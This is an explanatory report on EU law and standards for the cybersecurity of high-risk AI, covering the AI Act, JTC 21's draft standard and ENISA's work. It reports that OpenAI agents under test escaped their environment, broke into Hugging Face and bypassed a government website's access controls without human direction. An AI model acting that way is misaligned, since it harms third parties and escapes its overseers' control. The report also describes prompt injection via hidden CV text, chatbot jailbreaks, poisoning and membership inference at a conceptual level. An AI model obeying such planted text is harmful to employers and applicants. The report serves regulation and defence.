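# Cybersecurity standards for AI systems and the role of civil society in writing them

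## What a technical standard is and how it gains legal force

A cybersecurity standard for AI is a technical document that sets out how a developer should protect an AI system against attack, including which threats to consider, which defences to build and how to test them. Most such standards are voluntary, but in the European Union a standard can gain legal weight through a procedure that ties it to a particular law. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, relies on this procedure for its rules on high-risk systems. Whoever writes such a standard therefore has considerable influence over how much security the law requires in practice, which is the main reason consumer groups, trade unions and rights organisations have taken an interest in this technical work.

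The *AI Act* overview page from the European Commission, the EU's executive, lists CV-sorting software for recruitment among the high-risk uses, so a company that sells software for ranking job applicants has to meet the Act's strictest requirements. One of them, in Article 15, is that the tool be secure. For example, an applicant should not be able to reach the top of the ranking by hiding instructions to the model in white text at the foot of a CV. Article 15 does not specify how much protection is enough or which test would show that the tool has it, so a standard is supposed to specify both.

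### Standards and the documents they resemble

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), the EU's basic law on standards, defines a standard as a technical specification that a recognised body has adopted for repeated or continuous use and that is voluntary to follow. A technical specification is a document that lays down requirements for a product, process, service or system. Standards are classed as national, European or international according to who adopted them. National standards come from national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany. European standards come from CEN, which covers most fields; CENELEC, which covers electrical engineering; and ETSI, which covers telecommunications. International standards come mainly from ISO, which covers most fields, and the IEC, which covers electrical engineering, though the regulation also recognises the International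 Telecommunication Union.

A harmonised standard is a European standard that one of the three European standards organisations has adopted at the Commission's request, to help apply an EU law. A European standard on AI security that CEN started on its own initiative would therefore not be a harmonised standard.

For AI, CEN and CENELEC work through a joint committee, JTC 21, and the Danish standards body runs its secretariat. According to CEN-CENELEC, the committee adopts international standards from ISO and IEC where they fit and writes new documents where European law requires something different. The national bodies that make up CEN and CENELEC appoint the experts, collect comments in their own countries and cast the votes.

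Several other kinds of document resemble standards but work differently. A law binds everyone within its scope, so the AI Act will bind the maker of the hiring tool whether or not a standard exists. In a guideline, an authority explains how it interprets the law. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It requires the Commission to publish a guideline by 1 August 2027 on how the Act's requirements fit with older product-safety laws.

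An auditor issues a certificate after checking that a product or an organisation meets a standard. The certificate's legal value depends on that standard. A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how an organisation manages its AI work, would not be enough to show compliance with the Act. In reply to an inquiry that the European Ombudsman opened in September 2025, the European Commission reported that it had compared the standard with Article 17 of the Act, which requires a quality management system, and had found it unsuitable. The two texts use different concepts of "risk", and the management systems they describe serve different purposes.

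Codes of practice are the easiest to confuse with harmonised standards. They are sets of measures, drawn from the Act's obligations, that companies can sign up to. The best known covers general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPTs and Google's Gemini. The Commission presents that code as a compliance tool comparable to a harmonised standard, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date, notes that the code gives no presumption of conformity. In the Digital Omnibus, legislators cited this "limited legal effect" as a reason to stop requiring formal Commission approval of such codes.

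### Essential requirements and the presumption of conformity

The presumption of conformity is part of a method that the EU has used since 1985, originally under the name New Approach. Legislators write only the "essential requirements" into the law, which are the results a product must achieve to protect safety, health or other public interests. Private standards bodies work out the technical detail. The method was developed mainly for physical goods such as toys, lifts and building materials, and the AI Act extends it to AI systems such as software that ranks job applicants.

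A standard gets its legal force in stages. The Commission consults the European standards organisations, a committee of member states and the EU-funded stakeholder groups, then issues a standardisation request that sets the required content and a deadline. The standards organisations have one month to accept or refuse. If they accept, they write and adopt the text under their own procedures, while Commission officials attend as observers. The Commission then checks the standard against the request and the law and, if it passes, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette.

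From that moment, if a provider follows the standard, authorities must start from the presumption that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A cybersecurity standard therefore creates no presumption that the provider has met its duties on data quality or human oversight, and if the standard leaves out part of the cybersecurity requirements, the presumption does not cover that part either. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that each harmonised standard for the Act will have an annex matching legal requirements to clauses, to show what the standard covers.

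By following the standard, the maker of a recruitment tool gains a settled answer to what counts as compliance. It assesses its own product either way, because among the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, only biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, can currently require an independent assessment body. Like every provider of a high-risk system, it must also draw up technical documentation that demonstrates compliance, whether or not it follows the standard. A company may legally ignore the standard, but it then has to show by its own reasoning that the threats it considered, the defences it chose and the tests it ran satisfy Article 15. A regulator may disagree, possibly years after the product went on sale. For a small firm without a legal department, this can make a voluntary standard feel close to compulsory.

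Not following a standard has greater consequences for AI inside regulated products, because the manufacturer may then have to pay for an external assessment. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside assessor if it has applied harmonised standards. Under the amended Act, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI may use that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or common specifications, that cover all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can adopt when harmonised standards are missing or inadequate.

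The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements in general. If a high-risk AI system falls under that law and satisfies its conditions, the amended AI Act treats the system as also meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. The Cyber Resilience Act has its own supporting standards, so a provider may comply by following standards that JTC 21 did not write.

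### What the law asks of the standards bodies

The 2012 regulation leaves drafting to private organisations but sets conditions. Each European and national body must publish a work programme at least once a year, listing what it is preparing and how far it has got. The bodies must send drafts to one another and to the Commission on request, and must answer each other's and the Commission's comments within three months. While a harmonised standard is in preparation, national bodies may not publish anything that would undermine it, and once it exists they must withdraw conflicting national standards.

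Article 5 requires the European organisations to "encourage and facilitate" the representation of all relevant stakeholders, including small firms, consumer organisations and environmental and social groups, from the first proposal for a standard to its later revision. The organisations must make room for these groups, but the groups have no right to a seat or to a particular outcome. Except in justified cases, the EU pays grants for drafting requested standards only if these groups are appropriately represented and can take part.

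Civil society here means organisations that represent the public or affected groups rather than companies or the state. The EU funds four bodies to bring outside interests into standard-setting. ANEC represents consumers, ECOS the environment, and ETUC, the European Trade Union Confederation, workers. The fourth, SBS, represents small businesses, which are under-represented in standard-setting but hardly count as civil society. People in the field call the four "Annex III organisations", after the annex of the 2012 regulation that sets the criteria for funding. That annex is unrelated to Annex III of the AI Act, which lists high-risk uses.

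None of the four can vote on a standard. Since a 2022 amendment, only representatives of the national standards bodies may decide whether to accept a Commission request, open the work items needed for it, or adopt the finished text. After adoption, only member states and the European Parliament can file a formal objection arguing that a standard falls short of the law. The Commission may then refuse, restrict or withdraw the standard's citation. A consumer group that thinks a security standard is too weak has to persuade a member state or the Parliament to object.

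### The James Elliott judgment

A dispute over cracked floors in Dublin required the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, to decide the legal status of harmonised standards. James Elliott Construction had built a youth centre in Ballymun and laid the floors on crushed rock supplied by Irish Asphalt. Cracks made the building unusable, and the repairs cost €1.5 million. The Irish High Court found that pyrite in the rock had caused the damage and that the rock failed the Irish version of a harmonised standard, EN 13242, notably on sulphur content. On appeal, Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice had the power to interpret such a standard.

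In *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a harmonised standard "forms part of EU law" once the European Commission has published its reference, because the standard determines whether a product is presumed to comply with the relevant directive. The court accepted that a private organisation had written the standard and that a manufacturer could prove compliance by other means, but found that it still had legal effects. The standard implemented an EU directive, the Commission had initiated and supervised the work, and the legal effects began only when the Commission published the reference.

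However, the Court held that the standard did not bind an Irish judge in a contract dispute on how or when to test the rock, because the directive behind it governed access to the market, not private contracts. Cuccuru, in *The Public and Private Sides of Harmonized Standards*, nonetheless saw the judgment as extending the Court's jurisdiction and opening the way for judges to become more closely involved in technical standardisation.

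The Court noted that once a building material conforms to the harmonised standard, member states may not impose extra requirements on its sale or use. If the same reasoning applies to the AI Act, which uses the same legal mechanism, a lenient cybersecurity standard would limit what national governments can demand as well as what the Commission does.

The judgment also dealt with supervision. The Court observed that the mandate under which CEN had written the standard subjected the work to "detailed monitoring", and counted that among its reasons for treating the standard as EU law. Critics of AI standard-setting read this as a command to the European Commission to monitor drafting closely, though the Court's wording was more descriptive. When the Ombudsman put the passage to the Commission as a responsibility, the Commission accepted it as one, while insisting that the technical content remains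 the business of the standards organisations. It could hardly have answered otherwise, because if public supervision is part of what turns a private text into law, a standard written without it would have a weaker claim to legal force.

The Commission also argued that a draft standard has no legal effect and is not part of EU law until the Commission cites it. It concluded that the Court's judgment on public access to harmonised standards, *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), does not apply to drafts.

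### When the AI Act's requirements begin to apply

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council postponed them in the Digital Omnibus, citing delays in producing standards and other guidance and in setting up national authorities. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

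A system on the market before its compliance date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The maker of the hiring tool could therefore launch in November 2027 and keep selling the same version without meeting Article 15, although software of this kind seldom stays the same for long. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

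The standards have missed two deadlines. The first harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the European Parliament's research service listed all the others, including the one on cybersecurity, as still in development. Article 15 will apply to the hiring company even if the cybersecurity standard is not ready by December 2027. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to fill such a gap with common specifications, though it was considering guidance.

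## What counts as the cybersecurity of an AI system

Article 15 requires the maker of the hiring tool to make it secure, and the meaning of "secure" determines which attackers the company must guard against and whose losses count. Specialists usually start from three properties. The draft European standard on AI security, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), takes their definitions from the international standard ISO/IEC 27000. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see information, so a rival who copies the CVs that the tool learned from breaches it. Integrity means that information is accurate and complete, and someone who secretly edits the applicants' scores damages it. Availability means that authorised users can use the system when they need it, which they cannot do if an attacker floods it with requests until recruiters are unable to log in.

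### A narrow and a broad meaning

*Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023), a report for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, describes two ways to understand the cybersecurity of AI. The narrow one is protection against attacks on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of an AI system's components, data and processes throughout the system's life. The broad one adds features that people in the field group under "trustworthiness", such as data quality, human oversight, accuracy, explainability and traceability.

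The report uses the narrow meaning but also considers the broad one, because the two overlap in practice. A recruiter who reviews the tool's rankings may be the first to notice that someone has tampered with it, and a firm that records where its training data came from will find manipulated data more easily.

The choice between the broad and narrow senses matters a lot to people outside the company. If the hiring tool ranks women lower because its training data was skewed, that is a security matter only in the broad sense. In 2023 Bezombes and colleagues expected JTC 21 to work on the broad version, but the draft the committee sent out for public enquiry in May 2026 is narrow and leaves data governance, human oversight and the protection of fundamental rights to other documents. This is defensible, since the AI Act has separate requirements for data and oversight, but it means that someone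 worried about skewed data has to raise the problem under a different standard.

The draft also leaves out conventional cybersecurity, such as patching servers and protecting passwords, and deals only with weaknesses specific to AI. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) propose identifying these weaknesses by imagining that the AI model is replaced with a program that follows fixed, human-written rules, and asking whether the weakness disappears. Instructions to the model in white text would not affect a program that only counts years of experience, so that weakness is specific to AI. A stolen administrator password would still work, so that weakness is conventional. The draft therefore covers a thief who extracts applicants' CVs from the model but not one who gets them with the password, although the harm to the applicants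 is the same.

People also use "AI cybersecurity" to mean using AI for defence, for example to spot intrusions in a company's network, or using AI to carry out attacks. Such attacks are part of the background to the recommendations on "machine-speed threats" that ENISA (2026) published in July. The hiring company might worry about both, but Article 15 concerns the security of the tool itself.

### The wording of the law and the draft

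Article 15(5), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to withstand "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. The word "attempts" excludes accidents. "Unauthorised third parties" seems to exclude the provider's own staff, and perhaps its customers. "Alter" is an odd choice, because someone can steal training data from a model without altering anything. But the same paragraph later lists confidentiality attacks among those that a provider must address where appropriate.

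Recital 76, in the Act's explanatory preamble, defines cybersecurity slightly differently. It adds resilience against attempts to compromise a system's "security properties", which brings theft into the definition. It also describes the people making the attempts as "malicious third parties" rather than unauthorised ones. A researcher who probes the hiring tool for bias without permission is unauthorised but not malicious, whereas a contractor who uses a valid login to sabotage a candidate is malicious but authorised, at least to log in.

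Recitals are not legally binding, although Nolte and colleagues note that the Court of Justice has given them considerable authority. The drafters of the standard copied the recital's wording, including "malicious third parties", into their formal definition of cybersecurity for AI systems, but they used "unauthorized third parties" in their introduction. If the definition stays in the final standard and the Commission cites it, one could argue that the presumption of conformity does not cover attempts that are unauthorised but not malicious.

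The practical difference may be small, since a filter that catches hidden instructions works the same way regardless of why someone hid them. The difference is more likely to matter earlier, when a provider decides which threats to list.

Both formulas are limited to protecting the AI system. The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 defines cybersecurity more widely, to include protecting a system's users and "other persons affected by cyberthreats". Nolte and colleagues point out that this definition covers both accidental and deliberate causes, whereas the AI Act treats accidents as a matter of robustness. They see a conflict because a certificate under the Cybersecurity Act can count as proof that a system meets the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. ENISA's work on AI threats was also broader. According to *The risk of unreliable standards*, the main risks it identified included unintentional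 damage, failures, outages and disasters, but little of that expertise seems to have reached the AI Act.

### Robustness, accuracy and safety

Article 15 also requires accuracy and robustness. Accuracy is how often the system is right, and the provider must declare it in the instructions for use, along with the metric. Robustness is the ability to withstand unintended errors and faults. If a hospital buys a new X-ray machine and its diagnostic model starts to misread the slightly different images, that is a failure of robustness. The same wrong diagnosis would be a failure of cybersecurity if someone had doctored the image to cause it.

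The law requires a high-risk AI system to be "as resilient as possible" against faults but only "resilient" against attacks. Nolte and colleagues infer that the standard for security is slightly lower, possibly because a provider has more control over its own errors than over attackers.

Machine-learning researchers call resistance to deliberate attack "adversarial robustness", while the Act treats it as part of cybersecurity. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) also uses "robustness" in the researchers' sense, and *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) says the Act's definition of robustness remains insufficiently specified. Researchers often measure robustness as the drop in accuracy between clean and disturbed data, so a provider that picks a flattering accuracy metric may also make its system look more robust than it is.

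All the high-risk requirements are meant to protect safety, health and fundamental rights. An insecure system is often unsafe, but a secure one can be too. For example, a medical tool may recommend a dangerous dose even if nobody has tampered with it.

### The main kinds of attack

In data poisoning, an attacker manipulates the data that a model learns from, so the model learns the wrong patterns. For example, spammers might report thousands of junk messages as legitimate until a mail filter starts letting similar ones through. Article 15(5) mentions only the training data set, but the draft's definition also includes data that a model looks up during use, such as the staff handbook that a company chatbot consults.

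Most firms build their models from a component that someone else has trained, and model poisoning means tampering with that component. For example, a bank might download a free speech-recognition model for its telephone line, unaware that someone had altered it to transcribe certain names incorrectly. Callers with those names would have trouble accessing their accounts, and the bank would struggle to find the cause because its own data would be clean.

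In model evasion, the attacker changes only the model's input, sometimes so slightly that a person would see nothing wrong. A few stickers on a speed-limit sign could make a car's camera system read a higher number, endangering the passengers and anyone crossing the road.

A confidentiality attack need not change the AI system. The attacker can question a model and infer confidential information from its answers. For example, an employer might use a technique called membership inference to discover that a hospital's model was trained on a job candidate's patient records, which would harm the candidate. If the attacker instead reconstructs the model's parameters or hidden instructions, the harm falls mainly on the company that built the model.

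In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in text that a model reads. The injection is direct when the attacker types the instructions in, and indirect when the attacker hides them in a document or web page that the system processes later. The white text in the CV is an indirect injection, since the recruiter uploads the file without knowing about the hidden instructions. The employer may hire the wrong person, and honest applicants rank lower, probably without finding out why.

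The drafters of the standard added prompt injection, which is not on the list of attacks in Article 15(5) of the Act. Nolte and colleagues treat that list as open-ended, and the hidden instructions used in prompt injection arguably already fit its phrase about inputs "designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The list ends with "model flaws", a term with no established meaning in machine-learning research. It could refer to ordinary coding errors or to any weakness an attacker could exploit. Nolte and colleagues prefer the second reading.

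### How well defences hold

No defence can guarantee full protection against these attacks. Nolte and colleagues explain that nobody can foresee every type of attack, and that even when a type is known, attackers keep adapting to the defences. Their paper is a legal analysis that draws on machine-learning research, so it supports the general point but does not show how often a particular defence fails. The European standard's drafters also write that it is impossible to eliminate all cybersecurity risks and that defensive techniques are more mature for some kinds of system than for others.

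Article 15(5) requires defences to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", and the Act allows some risk to remain if it is acceptable, so somebody has to decide how much is acceptable. In most of the examples above, applicants, patients or pedestrians would bear that risk, and they have no contract with the provider through which they could object.

### Hard cases

Suppose a user persuades a recruitment chatbot to ignore its rules and reveal what other candidates earn. The user has an account and may type anything, so on a strict reading they are not an "unauthorised third party". Several sources favour a wider reading. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, Article 15 covers users as well as outsiders who try to get round a system's safeguards, and Nolte and colleagues place such "jailbreaks" closer to cybersecurity than to robustness. In *On the role of ENISA in cybersecurity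 for AI*, an opinion paper by the agency's advisory group, Beltrán Pardo, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) write that security should cover the circumvention of safety measures. The draft's definition of direct prompt injection also fits this case.

The wider reading makes more sense, because otherwise an attacker could escape the definition by opening an account. The provider then has to defend the chatbot against its own users. The drawback is that a journalist or rights group testing the chatbot for discrimination may do much the same things as an attacker. Here the word "malicious" is useful, since it gives them an argument that they are not attackers. (For an ordinary shopping chatbot the question hardly arises, because Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems.)

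Artists who alter their images before posting them, so that models cannot learn from them, are harder to classify. By technique alone, this is data poisoning, because the artists are manipulating data that a model may learn from. But they need nobody's permission to change their own pictures, and protecting one's work is hardly malicious, so neither the Act's wording nor the draft's fits well. Both fit better if the artists intend to damage the model and not just to keep their style out of it.

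In practice the label may not matter much. A provider that screens its training data for manipulation will tend to catch the artist's pictures along with an attacker's, whatever the motive. If the provider discards them, the artist gets what they wanted. If it removes the alteration and trains on the pictures anyway, it has used a security measure to override the artist's refusal. The definition does not distinguish between the two responses. Article 15 will seldom apply directly, since most image generators are not high-risk systems, but the draft's introduction allows for its use on other systems too.

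A leak can also hurt the people whose records are in the training data while doing the company almost no harm. If someone works out from a psychiatric clinic's model that a named person was a patient there, the model still runs as before and its trade secrets are safe. The draft clearly covers this attack, because its definition of confidentiality attacks includes membership inference. It is less clear whether the harm to the patient counts, because a note to the definition of cybersecurity risk refers to threats that "cause harm to an organization", a phrase based on the general security standard ISO/IEC 27000. A provider that took the note literally could rate the leak as a minor risk and spend little on preventing it.

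Other passages support the opposite reading. The draft's introduction mentions harm to safety, health and fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Recital 77* page reproduces a passage of the AI Act stating that security assessments under the Cyber Resilience Act should consider fundamental rights where relevant. Adding "or a person" to the note would remove most of the doubt.

If the patient data got out by accident, neither Article 15(5) nor the draft's definition of cybersecurity would cover the leak, because there would be no "attempt". The draft's definition of a cybersecurity incident would cover it, however, since it requires no attacker. The EU's data protection law applies whether or not there was an attack, so the patient would still have some protection. Beltrán Pardo and colleagues nonetheless asked for extra attention to the rights of people whose data an AI system contains,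 because that data is often not explicitly visible.

The definition is least suited to cases in which an AI agent breaks into someone else's system of its own accord. According to Reuters' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* (2026), an agent that OpenAI was testing in a controlled environment escaped in July 2026, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, an AI startup. The legal news service MLex (2026) reported that no human had directed it to do so. By mid-October OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents of what researchers call misalignment, in which a model ignores instructions or does things its developer neither authorised nor wanted. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes one in which an agent bypassed the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data.

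Hugging Face suffered a cyberattack in the ordinary sense, but neither Article 15(5) nor the draft's definition fits, because both treat the AI system as the target and here it was the source. Nobody had exploited a vulnerability in the agent. The incident does not quite count as malicious use of AI either, since no malicious person was using the agent. If a stranger had planted instructions on a web page that sent the agent to Hugging Face, the same break-in would have counted as indirect prompt injection. A provider could therefore apply the draft's definition exactly without considering whether its agent might attack somebody else. The 2019 Cybersecurity Act's definition fits the incident better, because it includes other affected people and does not depend on intent.

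Other parts of the AI Act might fill the gap. The European Commission considers the Act's existing definitions sufficient to cover agents. A high-risk agent would also have to meet the robustness requirement, which extends to faults that arise when a system interacts with other systems. But OpenAI was testing general-purpose models, for which Nolte and colleagues found no explicit robustness requirement in the Act.

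The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. The Commission told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said this did not give enough legal certainty and that the Act would need an update if the exemption did cover such cases. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 December, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, that formal investigations of both companies could open that month, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

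## What ENISA does and which gaps it found

ENISA, the EU agency behind the 2023 study by Bezombes and colleagues, was set up in 2004, according to the European Commission's *Evaluation of the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA)* (2026). The Cybersecurity Act of 2019 gave it a permanent mandate. It helps member states apply EU cybersecurity law, acts as secretariat to the network of national incident-response teams and prepares certification schemes. In the proposal *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026), the European Commission estimated that ENISA's budget would average €49 million a year for 2028 to 2034. It called this an 81.5% increase, which implies a modest 2025 budget of about €27 million. The think tank interface has asked whether the agency is equipped for all the tasks recent laws have given it.

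ENISA mostly maps existing standards and gives advice. It does not write European standards, which only CEN, CENELEC and ETSI can adopt, and standards committees are free to ignore its mapping. In April 2024, for example, ENISA published a report that lists existing standards for each requirement of the Cyber Resilience Act, with its assessment of how much of the requirement they cover and where the gaps are, according to its *Product Security and Certification* page.

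ENISA has a seat on the advisory forum that the AI Act created. It has also had its own working group on AI, with 15 members from companies, public bodies, universities and associations. ETSI was one of the group's seven observers, according to Digital Watch's *ENISA launches working group on AI cybersecurity*.

### Certificates as another way to show compliance

ENISA comes closest to writing rules when it prepares a certification scheme. The 2019 Cybersecurity Act, in the consolidated text on EUR-Lex (2025), defines a European scheme as a "comprehensive set of rules, technical requirements, standards and procedures" for certifying digital products, services or processes. ENISA drafts a scheme at the Commission's request, and the Commission adopts it. An assessment body can then examine a product and certify it at one of three levels (basic, substantial or high), depending on the risk of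 its intended use. At the basic level, a scheme may let the manufacturer assess the product itself and issue a "statement of conformity".

If the scheme's reference is published in the Official Journal, a system with such a certificate or statement is presumed under Article 42(2) of the AI Act to meet the cybersecurity requirement of Article 15, as far as the certificate or statement covers it. The maker of the hiring tool could then present a certificate instead of following JTC 21's cybersecurity standard.

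This route can't be used yet because there is no European certification scheme for AI. Digital Watch's *EU revises Cybersecurity Act to streamline certification* reported in January 2026 that the EU had adopted only one scheme since 2019. That scheme, EUCC, uses the Common Criteria, an international method for evaluating the security of IT products. Schemes for cloud services, 5G and digital identity had stalled. Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 Changes to the EU cybersecurity certification framework* (2026) describes how the cloud scheme set off a dispute among member states over whether certification should go beyond technical matters.

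Article 42(2) does not say that the scheme must be specific to AI, but the existing Common Criteria scheme would need additions to cover attacks such as data poisoning. ENISA's *Mind the Gap in Standardisation of Cybersecurity for Artificial Intelligence*, which announced the 2023 study, reported that the agency was already examining whether an AI scheme was needed and feasible. Pascu (2025), in *AI and Cybersecurity*, presented the agency's preliminary results, which were that the Common Criteria and cloud schemes would need AI-specific controls, and that assessors would need evaluation standards for machine learning and guidelines for judging the risks of particular systems. Pascu stressed that this was "a feasibility study, not a full-fledged AI cybersecurity scheme".

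Pascu lists retraining among the difficulties. A certificate covers the model that the assessor examined, and a system that keeps learning may soon differ from that model. Certificates for different parts of a product also have to fit together. In an earlier presentation, Pascu gave the example of a private clinic that rents a cloud platform, trains a model on its patients' X-rays to detect osteoporosis and sells the tool to other clinics. A certificate for the platform would give the buyers little information about whether the clinic's model leaks patient data.

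### The 2023 gap study

ENISA published the study in March 2023, when the AI Act was still a draft. Bezombes and colleagues examined which existing standards could support the security of AI and what was missing. They concentrated on ISO, IEC, CEN-CENELEC and ETSI, whose work could become harmonised standards, and matched the standards to ten requirements of the draft Act, including record-keeping and cybersecurity.

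Experts working for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, cited a survey that counted more than 250 documents on AI, and they thought it had probably missed many. They found it "almost impossible" to get access to the contents, especially of texts still in development, so they could judge the relevance of those texts only by their titles. A consumer group would hardly have found access easier than the agency's experts did.

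The AI documents ENISA reviewed dealt mainly with terminology, risk management, data quality and the robustness of neural networks. JTC 13, the CEN-CENELEC committee for cybersecurity, was following two international drafts specifically on AI security. One of them, ISO/IEC 27090, was to give guidance on threats to AI systems but had only reached the preparatory stage. An ETSI group on AI security, set up in 2019, had published five reports on topics such as the data supply chain and the role of hardware. The reports were meant to prepare for later standards and set no binding requirements.

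Bezombes and colleagues therefore looked to general standards for practical protection. The most important were ISO/IEC 27001 on managing information security, its companion ISO/IEC 27002 on security controls, and ISO 9001 on quality management. They reasoned that AI is essentially software, so measures that protect software also help protect AI if someone explains how to apply them. For instance, a quality standard may already contain measures against data manipulation, but a developer searching it for "data poisoning" would not find the term.

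The study covered attacks on confidentiality, integrity and availability. Attacks on availability can also be specific to AI, such as a "sponge example", an input designed to make a model compute for so long that it may stop serving other users. The study found ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002 relevant to all three properties, and ISO 9001 relevant mainly to integrity and availability.

The main weakness of this approach is that ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO 9001 apply to an organisation, not to a particular system. The hiring company could hold an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate because it manages passwords, staff access and backups well, even if nobody there had tested the tool with white text in a CV. Bezombes and colleagues wrote that a developer has to analyse the specific system to choose the right defences. They named ETSI's method for threat analysis and ISO/IEC 15408, the standard behind the Common Criteria,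 as aids.

Some defences were also too immature to standardise. Research on evasion and poisoning was still developing, and its results often could not be compared, so it was unclear what worked under which conditions. Models that continue to learn from their users were a particular problem, because they are easy to poison and their new data is very hard to check in real time.

Tracing data and components helps a firm detect tampering, and the study found a gap there too. Training data may come from many sources and pass through several transformations, and a model may contain parts from other companies or open-source projects. Bezombes and colleagues were not quite consistent about the gap's cause. In their summary they wrote that existing standards did not seem to address tracing, but in their conclusions they wrote that several standards and drafts covered it well and that practice lagged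 behind. If the conclusions are right, another standard would not help much.

ENISA found that standards lacked reliable metrics and testing procedures suited to machine learning. It gave the example of precision and recall. For the hiring tool, precision is the share of shortlisted applicants who are suitable, and recall is the share of suitable applicants who make the shortlist. If users know the normal values, a sudden change may reveal an attack. ENISA noted that this works better against large-scale attacks than against specific ones. A single applicant who hides text in a CV would barely change either figure.

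No standard adequately described the skills and tools that people need to audit, test or certify the security of AI systems. The authors warned that assessment bodies without the right competences could make bad assessments "and even bias the market".

### The eight recommendations and what became of them

The study made eight recommendations. Some have advanced through the AI Act, and a few through the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

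1. Use a common terminology for AI security, including a classification of attacks. This has partly happened. JTC 21's draft defines the main attacks, but in June 2025 ENISA's Advisory Group was still stressing the need for standardised terms within the EU.
2. Write guidance on applying software-security standards to AI, and monitor areas where the technology is not ready. ENISA published a framework of good practices three months later, and standards bodies have since produced documents of their own. The Advisory Group nevertheless asked for a practical guide in 2025, so this too is only partly done.
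3. Make standards reflect the nature of machine learning, with suitable metrics, tests and tracing of data and components. For the AI Act this remains open, because the harmonised standard on cybersecurity is still a draft.
4. Establish links between cybersecurity committees and AI committees. There has been some progress, since JTC 21's draft takes basic definitions from the ISO/IEC 27000 series, which is the cybersecurity committees' field. How closely the committees cooperate is hard to judge from outside.
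5. Base security requirements on an analysis of each system and, where needed, on standards for particular sectors. The Act supports the first half by requiring defences that suit the circumstances and risks. Security baselines for particular sectors were still among the Advisory Group's requests in 2025.
6. Fund research where immature technology holds back standards, and promote benchmarking. The money has arrived, at least in part. The Commission puts EU investment at €200 million by the end of the current long-term budget, though this covers AI tools for cyberdefence as well as the security of AI. The Advisory Group was still asking for benchmarks in 2025.
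7. Support standards for the tools and competences of assessors. ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006 in 2025, but it concerns bodies that audit how an organisation manages AI, not people who test whether a system is secure. The Commission also plans criteria for outside evaluators, but only for those who examine general-purpose models. Most of this gap remains.
8. Keep the AI Act consistent with other cybersecurity laws. Legislators have largely done this, by recognising certificates in Article 42(2) and compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act in the 2026 amendments. The study also asked how the three certification levels would apply to the AI Act, which will stay theoretical until there is a scheme.

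Most providers of high-risk AI assess their own systems. This may make the shortage of qualified assessors less of a problem, but it makes the lack of agreed tests more serious, because no outside expert will notice if a provider has chosen an easy test.

### Advice since the study

ENISA followed the study with its *Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI*, one of a series of reports on AI that it published on 7 June 2023. Agence Europe covered the series in *Artificial intelligence, ENISA recommends more testing and collaboration to limit cybersecurity risks*. The framework's layers are general cybersecurity, AI-specific practices and sector-specific practices. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI?*, the AI layer includes assessing social as well as technical threats and managing risks throughout a system's life. The maker of the hiring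 tool would secure its servers, then defend the model against hidden instructions, then consider risks specific to recruitment. The framework combines general software security with the analysis of a particular use, which the gap study had kept separate, but it is only advice and gives no presumption of conformity.

In June 2025 ENISA's Advisory Group published its opinion on the agency's role in AI security. Under the Cybersecurity Act, the group consists of experts who represent interests such as the technology industry, small firms, academia, the European standards organisations and consumer groups. Its opinions do not bind the agency. Thirteen people signed this one, including Bart Preneel, a cryptographer at KU Leuven, and Eva Fogelström of Ericsson. The opinion gives their names but not the interests they represent, so readers cannot tell from it whether a consumer representative took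 part.

Beltrán Pardo and colleagues wanted ENISA to publish minimum security baselines for different kinds of AI system, organisation and application, with metrics and benchmarks for testing systems against them. Ideally, the baselines would come from standards bodies, or a private third party could oversee them, as Euro NCAP does for car safety. The group also wanted a simple risk worksheet for small firms, a process for reporting vulnerabilities in AI systems, and a grid showing where the security requirements of different EU laws overlap. They asked ENISA to monitor standardisation too, but only in one sentence of the opinion, in a passage about market analysis.

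The request for standard contract clauses may have the most practical force. Governments would use the clauses when buying AI, and suppliers would have to prove that they met the baselines. A contract binds the supplier even if the system is not high-risk and no harmonised standard exists. But the clauses would reach only companies that sell to governments, and the hiring tool's maker might not be one of them.

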